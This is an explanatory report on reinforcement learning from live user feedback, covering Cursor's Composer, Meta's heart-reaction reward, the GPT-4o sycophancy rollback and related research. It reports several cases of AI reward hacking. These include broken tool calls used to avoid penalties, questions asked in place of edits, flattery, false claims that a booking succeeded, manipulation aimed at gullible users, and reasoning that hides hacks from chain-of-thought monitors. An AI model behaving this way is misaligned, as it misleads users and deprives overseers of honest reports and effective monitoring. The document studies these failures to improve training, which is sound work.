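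Cursor did not report whether customers stayed or whether the model kept its abilities over the long run. Its regression tests should catch a sudden loss of ability, but a gradual one is harder to detect. If each update made the model 0.2% worse at some rarely used skill, most tests would miss it, yet 30 updates, or about six days of continuous updating, would reduce that skill by nearly 6%.

Cursor also trained Composer on one objective for all users. It is exploring versions for particular organisations, but each version would have far less data to learn from.

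The A/B tests suggest that live RL improved a model that was already in use. The most important missing comparison is with ordinary training that uses the same computing power in simulated environments, where Cursor could run many attempts at each task.

### What Cursor has done since

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026), so the published A/B results concern a model it soon replaced. Its later accounts of training emphasise methods used before release. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May, describes a model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

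Composer 2.5 also learned from written hints through a form of self-distillation in which a model learns to act without a hint as it would with one. If the model calls a nonexistent tool once in a session with hundreds of valid calls, the final reward will hardly reflect the mistake. The trainer therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the faulty call and records how this changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model towards those probabilities, for that turn only and without the reminder in its context. The method could in principle help with live data too, but Cursor describes it only as part of Composer 2.5's training.

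Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, still used data from users when they jointly trained Grok 4.5, released in July. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the training data included trillions of tokens from developers' real sessions with agents. Cursor does not mention updating the model from live use. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), from September, describe further training before release and do not mention live updates either.

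SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, for $60 billion according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. In November, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product had been renamed Grok Build. It is not publicly known whether the five-hour loop still runs.

The pace of these releases is a problem for live RL. From Composer 2 to Grok 4.7, five models appeared in about six months. Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model, and the developer cannot simply copy an older model's learned weight changes into a different network. The developer can reuse the data, though it comes from a different policy. The improvements from live RL are lost when the old model is replaced, unless the developer trains the new model on that data or runs live RL on the new model.

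### Which other products update live?

Cursor's competitors describe a different practice, in which they train a model with RL and then release it. Cognition trained Windsurf Tab v2 with RL, revised the reward when the model behaved badly, and ran A/B tests on users before launch. It trained its coding agent, SWE-1.6, in a growing collection of RL environments, according to Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. GitHub trains its Copilot completion model on code from nearly 10 million repositories, then uses SFT and RL. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company releases a new model only when statistically significant improvements hold up in developers' real work. The company uses users' reactions in these tests to help choose which model to release, but not to retrain it continuously.

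Trajectory, a start-up founded by the former Windsurf researcher Ronak Malde, is trying to offer learning from use as a service. Its early-access customers include Harvey, Decagon and Rogo, which make AI tools for law, customer service and finance. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), Malde called the current stage "pseudo-continual learning", in which data arrives continuously but Trajectory trains on it in separate batches and then uploads the new model.

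Malde said a complete real-time system was still far off. Self-distillation became unstable in a model with 120 billion parameters on tasks that took 50 to 100 tool calls. As the model strayed from the route the hinted version would have taken, constant correction taught it to hesitate, and it used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more and more. He reported that self-distillation with several remedies combined outperformed RL in a model of that size on a benchmark of long office tasks, but he gave no scores.

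As far as public documents show, Cursor is the only maker of coding assistants that runs a live training loop, though other companies may be running them without announcing it.

### An older loop at Lyft

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Tab as the first successful use of online RL to improve a production service. But Lyft's matching system, which also used online RL, launched worldwide earlier, in 2021.

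According to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), the system estimates how much a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn in the hours ahead. If a driver's current position is worth $60 and a $15 trip would end somewhere worth $50, the trip's advantage is $15 + $50 − $60 = $5, ignoring cancellations and the time the trip takes. Every few seconds, the system chooses the set of matches with the highest total advantage, then uses the outcomes to correct its estimates. With a learning rate of 0.1, this trip would raise the estimated value of the starting position to $60.50.

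In month-long experiments, requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations by 3%. Lyft alternated between the old and new systems instead of running ordinary A/B tests. All riders draw on the same drivers, so better matching for one group would have affected the other and made the comparison misleading. The effects took two to three hours to settle, so each period had to last more than four hours.

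Lyft has evidence that its system followed changing conditions, and Cursor has not published evidence of this kind. When demand rose and drivers were scarce in Miami around New Year's Eve, Lyft's estimate of a driver's value rose above the previous week's level, then returned to it within days. The gains for Tab and Composer could have come from a model gradually approaching one good fixed policy, in which case Cursor could eventually have stopped training without losing anything.

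Lyft's system is also easier for people to inspect than Cursor's. Azagirre and colleagues decided against a deep neural network because it would not be transparent enough for such a critical system. Lyft's engineers can plot the driver values on a map and see whether they make sense, whereas a Composer update changes all the weights of a large network.

Even so, Lyft's system caused trouble for other teams. Sébastien Martin, who helped build it, told Kellogg Insight (*At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”*, 2023) that a pricing team, for example, needs everything else to stay constant during an experiment, but the matching algorithm keeps changing. A software company would face the same problem if it tested a new editor layout for a week while the model behind it changed several times a day. It would at least have to give the test and control groups the same sequence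 of models.

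## How well do users' reactions measure success?

Lyft could learn from clear outcomes, since a ride either takes place or doesn't. Chatbots and coding assistants seldom get results this clear, so their developers have to infer success from what users do next.

### What a deployed system can observe

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | Whether it looked useful at that moment | Errors that appear later |
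| Keeping an edit | Whether the user left the work in place | Faults nobody noticed, and good work the user removed because plans changed |
| Repeating a request | Usually, that the first answer fell short | What was wrong with it, and users who gave up instead |
| Rating or emoji | The opinion of a user who chose to give one | Everyone else's opinion, and errors the user can't detect |
| Written correction | What the user now wants | Whether the user is right, and whether the first request asked for it |
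| Silence | Very little on its own | The difference between a satisfied user and one who gave up |
| Delayed outcome, such as a returned purchase or a bug report | Whether the work held up | Which of the model's actions caused it |

Even counting how often users give feedback is difficult. Three teams classified messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and got very different answers. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages, and labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used a model. Its figures imply that in 36% of follow-ups the user tried again with some feedback, and that fewer than 2% were praise. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used a small sample labelled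 by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages from users.

Studies disagree partly because they define feedback differently. In their training data, Peng and colleagues treat a follow-up question on the same subject as mildly positive because it signals engagement. Liu and colleagues treat a request for information missing from the answer as negative. The same message could therefore raise the reward in one system and lower it in another. Automatic labelling also introduces errors. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had identified by hand.

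### When users thank the model for failing

In an invented example, a model succeeds at 40% of its tasks, and users thank it after 90% of successes and 50% of failures. Out of 100 tasks, users thank it for 36 of the 40 successes and 30 of the 60 failures. Failures therefore make up 30 of the 66 thanked attempts, or about 45%.

The share of thanked attempts that are failures depends on how often the model succeeds. If users thank it for 90% of its successes and 50% of its failures, a model that succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks would be thanked for 72 successes and 10 failures, so 12% of the thanked attempts would be failures. If it succeeded at 10 of the 100, the share would be 83%. Thanks are therefore least reliable on the tasks the model does worst, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

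The damage also depends on the training method. SFT on the thanked attempts would teach the model to reproduce 30 failures along with 36 successes. RL is less affected in principle. If thanks earn a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a success earns 0.9 on average and a failure 0.5, so the model still gains reward by succeeding more often. But detecting a small improvement in the success rate takes about six times as many tasks with thanks as with the true outcomes.

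A bigger problem is that the model can learn to get more thanks without succeeding more often. Suppose it succeeds on 40% of tasks, users thank it after 90% of successes and 50% of failures, and the reward is 1 for thanks and 0 otherwise. If warmer wording raised the rate of thanks after failures to 70%, the average reward would rise by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Without the warmer wording, the model's success rate would have to rise from 40% to 70% to produce the same gain.

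Users may thank a model for a failure out of politeness, but also because they cannot see the outcome. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated customer service in which customers could not see the company's database, and 80% of the conversations that the system chose to learn from were failures. Users may also praise a model for doing something it shouldn't. Liu and colleagues found that much of the praise in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where visitors compare chatbots, came from people congratulating a model for breaking its safety rules.

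### Silence is not a complaint

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a signal such as copying an answer as a product of two factors, each of which is 0 or 1:

observed copy = preference × action

Users copy an answer only if they like it and have a reason to copy it, so the log looks the same for users who disliked an answer and users who liked it but had no reason to copy it.

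Suppose users like 80% of a model's factual answers and 80% of its conversational replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like, 5% of the conversational replies they like, and nothing they dislike. The copy rates are then 40% and 4%, so a developer who counted every uncopied answer as a failure would think the model succeeded ten times as often with factual answers as with conversational replies. Yet users liked 79% of the conversational replies they didn't copy (0.80 × 0.95 ÷ 0.96).

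Wang and colleagues train one predictor for whether a user likes an answer and another for how inclined the user is to react. Together, the predictors estimate the probability that a user liked an answer they didn't copy, and the reward model learns from that probability. On three datasets of rated answers, the method explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% when the reward model treated a lack of reaction as dislike.

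In these tests, the researchers simulated silence by hiding some of the ratings. Copy rates alone also cannot separate how often users like answers from how often they copy the answers they like. A copy rate of 40% could mean that users liked 80% of answers and copied half of those, or liked 50% and copied four-fifths of those. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimated probabilities are correct.

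### What Meta learned from hearts

Ratings are less ambiguous than silence, but few users give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the Love reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of replies receive one. The team chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a user loved on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. People who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often, so this correlation doesn't show that better replies kept users coming back.

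The team trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, using a million replies. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions that each version produced in A/B tests. The team then trained Llama 3 70B on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love, and tested three mixtures on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The table shows the A/B results and offline scores for helpfulness and safety.

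| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise means about 280 more per million replies. The smaller gain is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

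Users often leave a heart, or Love reaction, as they end a conversation, and the model trained to earn these reactions learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version that gave the reactions more weight sometimes repeated its goodbye at every turn. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model predicted Love reactions very well, but these mainly reflected whether a reply had a pleasing tone, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

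### Do written corrections teach more?

A written correction is more informative than a heart reaction because the user explains what to change. Liu and colleagues tested whether that extra information helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, using either the request alone or both the request and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations for each setting. They scored the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 requests from WildBench, which are longer and harder and come from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

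| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without → with complaint | WildBench, without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions in three of four cases and hurt on the harder ones in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that WildBench requests are already well specified, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. Their comparison of the new LMSYS answers fits this. A reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint in view in 19% of pairs when given only the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint. Many complaints apparently add a wish that the first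 message didn't contain. For example, someone who asks for a label on a chart's axis may not have thought of it before seeing the chart.

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, got better results from the same kind of data. They tested two forms of their approach, RL from Human Interaction, on Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, the model rewrites an answer using the user's follow-up and learns to prefer the rewrite. In the second, which needs no follow-up, a language model summarises the user's past conversations as a "persona", and a reward model picks the best and worst of 64 new answers for that persona. Both use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

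An AI judge with access to each user's history compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of comparisons before training, 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training on persona-based rewards. Much of this gain did not depend on users' reactions or histories. Llama won 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the feedback, and 47.9% after training on rewards that ignored the persona. The feedback therefore accounted for 5.7 points of a 19.5-point gain, and the persona for 3.4 points of an 18.8-point gain.

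Seeing the feedback added only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for answer length) and 1.2 points on Arena-Hard, two standard benchmarks of self-contained requests. Together with the WildBench results, this suggests that written feedback teaches a model what particular users want but helps much less with fully specified requests.

The data were fixed, so no user reacted to the model during training. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from training on users' live reactions to the model, but they didn't test this. They also replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations with new replies from Llama, so some complaints may have been about faults the new replies didn't have. The data also needed heavy filtering. Without a reward model to remove bad rewrites and low-quality examples, training on rewrites gained only 2.5 points in the evaluation on users' conversations.

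In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong but did not correct it. Training on the solutions rewritten in response raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had already located the errors, so the result shows what a model can learn from reliable complaints, which real users may not provide.

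### Turning reactions into a reward model

A reward model trained on past reactions can score answers that no user has seen, so it can score the several answers per prompt that GRPO compares.

To build their reward model, Peng and colleagues discarded the neutral messages that remained after sorting and kept 186,000 answers, each with one of four levels of feedback, from rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). For each new answer, the model estimates the probability that the feedback would exceed each of the first three levels. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6.

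The version with eight billion parameters did best on tests where an attractive style can distract from correctness. On the hard part of RM-Bench, it chose the right answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a more general test, seven of the eight beat it. Peng and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when Llama generated new answers throughout training, but only to 58.6 when it generated them all beforehand. The researchers did not try RL, because of its cost and instability.

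A few wrong labels can have a large effect. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, which labels a good refusal as bad. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 of these labels, 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, the four-billion-parameter version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But it also became too cautious about harmless requests, preferring a helpful answer 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

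### Which step earned the reaction?

An agent may search a repository, edit three files, run the tests and write a summary before the user responds. A complaint could be about any of these steps, which makes credit assignment difficult.

One solution is to collect reactions more often. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people play a game with an eight-billion-parameter model. The person described several of ten abstract shapes, and the model selected or deselected shapes after each message. After each round of about 330 games, an unmodified copy of the model used the person's later messages to judge whether each action had been right. Over six rounds of play and retraining, the share of games the model completed rose from 31% to 82%. This system used supervised fine-tuning on the well-received actions, not reinforcement learning. The game also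 suited the method, because the player knew the right answer and could respond to each move.

When a user reacts only at the end of a conversation, a reward model has to infer which part caused the reaction. Han and colleagues tested a simpler version of this problem. They took pairs of answers that annotators had compared and kept only one from each pair, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. However, the annotators had judged specific answers, whereas a real user's heart reaction may reflect an earlier reply or simply a good mood.

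A developer can also score each step separately, but adding up the scores can favour an attempt with a failed step. For example, an attempt with steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 totals 1.9, while one with two steps scored 0.8 each totals 1.6. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PURE that uses the lowest score instead of the sum, which favours the second attempt. The survey also describes a system that leaves out sessions where an outside fault, such as a failed service, makes it impossible to attribute the result to the agent.

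### Waiting, abstaining and combining

A delayed outcome can reveal failures that users did not notice at first. A customer may thank an agent for arranging a refund, then complain when the money doesn't arrive. Kongsilp proposes learning from such later actions, but the delay makes the data stale. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, data that arrived after a week would come from a model more than 30 versions old. It is also harder to attribute a later outcome to what the model did. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from a model's replies than Love reactions are.

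Abstaining, or learning nothing from unclear reactions, improves accuracy but leaves less data to learn from. When Peng and colleagues kept only the half of the comparisons with the largest differences in their reward model's scores, the model's accuracy rose from 78% to 87%. Kongsilp built a stricter system for interpreting reactions. It misread as successes 1.0% of the reactions in which users complained politely or gave up, down from 15.8%, but it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Abstaining doesn't help when a user is clear but mistaken, such as when they sincerely give thanks for a refund that never arrives.

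Combining signals can catch some of those cases. Suppose the developer in the invented example adds an automatic check that passes 80% of successes and 20% of failures, whether or not the user gave thanks. If the developer selects only attempts with both a pass and thanks, 100 tasks would yield about 29 successes and 6 failures. Failures would fall from 45% to 17% of the selected attempts, and the developer would keep 72% of all successes. The benefit shrinks if failures that users mistake for successes also tend to pass the check. An added signal can also create a new loophole. Zhang and colleagues cite a model that earned a bonus for mentioning items it had retrieved, and learned to make one search, copy an item into its answer and stop.

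The most promising combination uses a few verified outcomes to calibrate many easily collected reactions. If checks on a sample show that users thank the model after 90% of successes and 50% of failures, the developer can replace the raw reward with (thanks − 0.5) ÷ 0.4, where thanks is 1 or 0. The average corrected reward is then 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For a single group of users, this only shifts and rescales the reward, but it matters when groups thank the model at different rates. Without a correction for each group, mediocre work for users who thank the model often could receive a higher reward than good work for users who rarely do. The developer also has to keep measuring these rates, because a change in the model's tone can lead users to thank it more often for the same failures.

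## How do models exploit rewards taken from live use?

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye more often because the heart reactions it was rewarded for were only a rough measure of whether users liked its replies. Every reward a developer can compute from live use is similarly imperfect, and enough training on it can make a model worse.

### Why the true score eventually falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long training on an imperfect reward keeps helping. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then used RL to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising during training, while the true score rose at first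 and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as this later stage, in which the true reward falls as the measured reward rises.

A simple formula fits the gain in true score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and measures how far training has moved the outputs. α sets the early rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the reward's errors reduce it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and falls to zero when d is about 7.4. Under this formula, the gain always reaches zero at about 2.7 times the value of d at which it peaks.

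Random error in the reward cannot explain the fall. Suppose noise and true quality contribute equally to the differences between scores, and both follow a bell curve. An answer that scores two points above average is then one point better on average, so noise halves the progress but does not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the reward model keeps rewarding length even after it has stopped helping.

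Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization, but removing the reward model does not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods like DPO, which train directly on preferences. Correcting for length did not fix the problem in that study and may have made it worse.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the fall is not inevitable. The harm depends on whether the reward's errors lie in the behaviour that training pushes the model towards. A reward that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. But even a small error can do a lot of harm if it favours behaviour that the model already shows some of the time.

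Fresh feedback is live RL's one advantage here. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and trained a new reward model for each, the true score would rise by an extra β·d·log k. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from zero to about 5.1. This calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, and they did not test it. More rounds also don't help with errors in the feedback itself. The labels in their experiment were correct by definition, whereas real users can be wrong about what they are rating.

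### Composer's broken tool calls

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer exploited its reward during live training. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

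They do not give the underlying calculation, but the policy-gradient formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose users send 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the agent completes all the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.6. If the trainer subtracts this overall average from every reward, valid attempts at hard tasks have an average advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and training makes them less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other outputs become more likely. These include broken calls, which never enter the data and so are never directly made less likely. On easy tasks, valid attempts have an advantage of +0.4, so broken calls become rarer.

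This can happen without the agent planning to cheat, as long as it occasionally makes a broken call at first. The effect also depends on how the trainer sets the baseline. If the trainer could compare several valid attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, their advantages would average zero and this particular pressure would disappear.

The training data would even appear to show progress. If half of the attempts at hard tasks ended in a broken call, the remaining data would contain 110 successes in 150 attempts, or 73%, up from 60%. But users would have received 110 successes from 200 requests, or 55%.

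Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the invented case, a broken call would now get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.6. A valid attempt has an advantage of −0.4, so training would favour it over a broken call.

### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. Because it received no penalty for code it did not write, it learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, so it could not penalise them all heavily. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Jackson and colleagues report that editing rates fall steeply if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the behaviour, but it has not published the new formula.

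The example reward for Tab scores silence 0.05 higher than a suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance. This suits Tab because nobody asked for the suggestion. Someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug may well prefer an attempt with a 20% chance of acceptance to a question, but the same reward would always favor the question. A penalty of 0.1 per question would reverse that choice, while a much larger one would teach the agent to guess at requests it does not understand.

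With the broken calls, the model exploited the way Cursor collected its data, and with the questions, it exploited the reward formula. Jackson and colleagues warn that models can exploit every part of the production system, which also includes the users.

### How ratings helped to make GPT-4o a flatterer

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

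According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It is unknown how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

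The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had added to the reward, so a model that has learned to win ratings in the wrong way will do well on such a test. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have shown whether they were right. It released the update because users seemed to like it, which it later called the wrong decision.

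This was an ordinary release trained partly on user data. OpenAI recognised the problem on the third day and could return to the previous version. A live system updating at Composer's pace could have released about 14 more versions by then, each trained on reactions to a model that was already flattering people.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, with fresh conversations for each round. The model had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

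In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error from the booking tool that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, a chatbot therapist learned to encourage urges that users described, such as taking drugs, because users rewarded it for doing so.

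Most real people would not reward such a therapist, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users easy to exploit. Even when these users were 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Training can reinforce manipulation even if few users are exploitable, because the model can treat users differently. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable, and manipulation raises the reward by 1 with them and lowers it by 1 with anyone else. Manipulating everyone would change the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would suppress it. Manipulating only the exploitable users would raise the average by 0.02. An A/B test would show a tiny improvement, and very few of its participants would have encountered the manipulation.

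The harm also didn't show up on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, where the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than it had before training. Adding safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

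Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate all their users, and a model playing a gullible person may be easier to exploit than a real gullible person. The researchers also wrote the simulated users' gullibility into their descriptions, though the targeting persisted when they left it out. They found similar harm in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products.

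Some users may also give misleading feedback on purpose. Williams and colleagues list this data poisoning as one source of wrong feedback, and note that users could train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with a particular profile. In a single shared model, one group's feedback affects everybody. A small amount could be enough to change some behaviours. Peng and colleagues' reward model learned to score proper refusals lower when only 0.3% of its labels were wrong. Those labels came from ordinary complaints, and hostile users would choose their targets more carefully.

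### Do real users catch the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live RL, but argue that it is also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training.

This argument has some merit. Cursor found and fixed both of Composer's hacks, and a few days of wide use exposed a fault in GPT-4o that OpenAI's tests had missed. A simulator might never have revealed these problems, because its designers would have had to think of them first.

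But the claim holds only for hacks that a user or developer notices. A programmer can see that an agent has asked a question instead of editing, but has little reason to complain about one polite question. Cursor found the pattern by monitoring. A traveller who is told that a booking succeeded has no reason to complain until later, and someone who enjoys flattery may never complain. In these cases the user's reaction rewards the hack. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but a reward hack occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want.

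Fixing only the visible hacks can also favour the hidden ones. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that are rewarded for completing tasks and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a rule. Suppose a violation raises the reward by 0.3, and the monitor catches 20% of violations and subtracts 1 for each one it catches. A violation still raises the reward by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 on average. Training can increase that gain by making violations harder to detect, so more training can make the agent less safe.

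### When a penalty hides the evidence

Developers can sometimes spot hacks by reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes a frontier model whose reasoning revealed that it was cheating while repairing a code repository. This method works only while the model keeps writing about what it is doing.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a measured example of how training can spoil this evidence. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally fallen on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results, which come from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model:

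| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who counted only mentions would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. If hacks rose by 26%, as the associated features did, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop.

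Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such incidents give a misleading picture of how models behave, and that later models could inherit the distorted reasoning if it is used in their early training.

Live RL could produce the same effect with no explicit penalty. If users can read a model's reasoning and react badly when it reveals a shortcut, their reactions will train the model to stop revealing them. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward is sensible, but it does not guarantee honest reasoning. Williams and colleagues trained their model without written reasoning, yet when they later asked it to reason before replying, its reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

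### Penalties that change during training

If a model keeps finding new exploits, the developer can keep adding penalties. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers along with their rewards. It looks for undesirable patterns among the answers that training is reinforcing, and may add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list. The reward becomes:

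reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

The system drops a penalty once no answer in a step triggers it.

Researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and story writing. They estimated true quality with separate benchmarks, on which higher scores are better.

| Task | Training | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 |
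|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Story writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Story writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used only the reward model, the reward kept rising while quality fell, as in the curve Gao and colleagues found. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the reasoning, which the reward model never scored. When writing stories, the model came to name the online forum the prompts were from in 59% of its reasoning traces, up from 1%.

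Dynalize ended with a lower reward but produced better work. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the advantage was about as large when Kimi-K3 judged instead.

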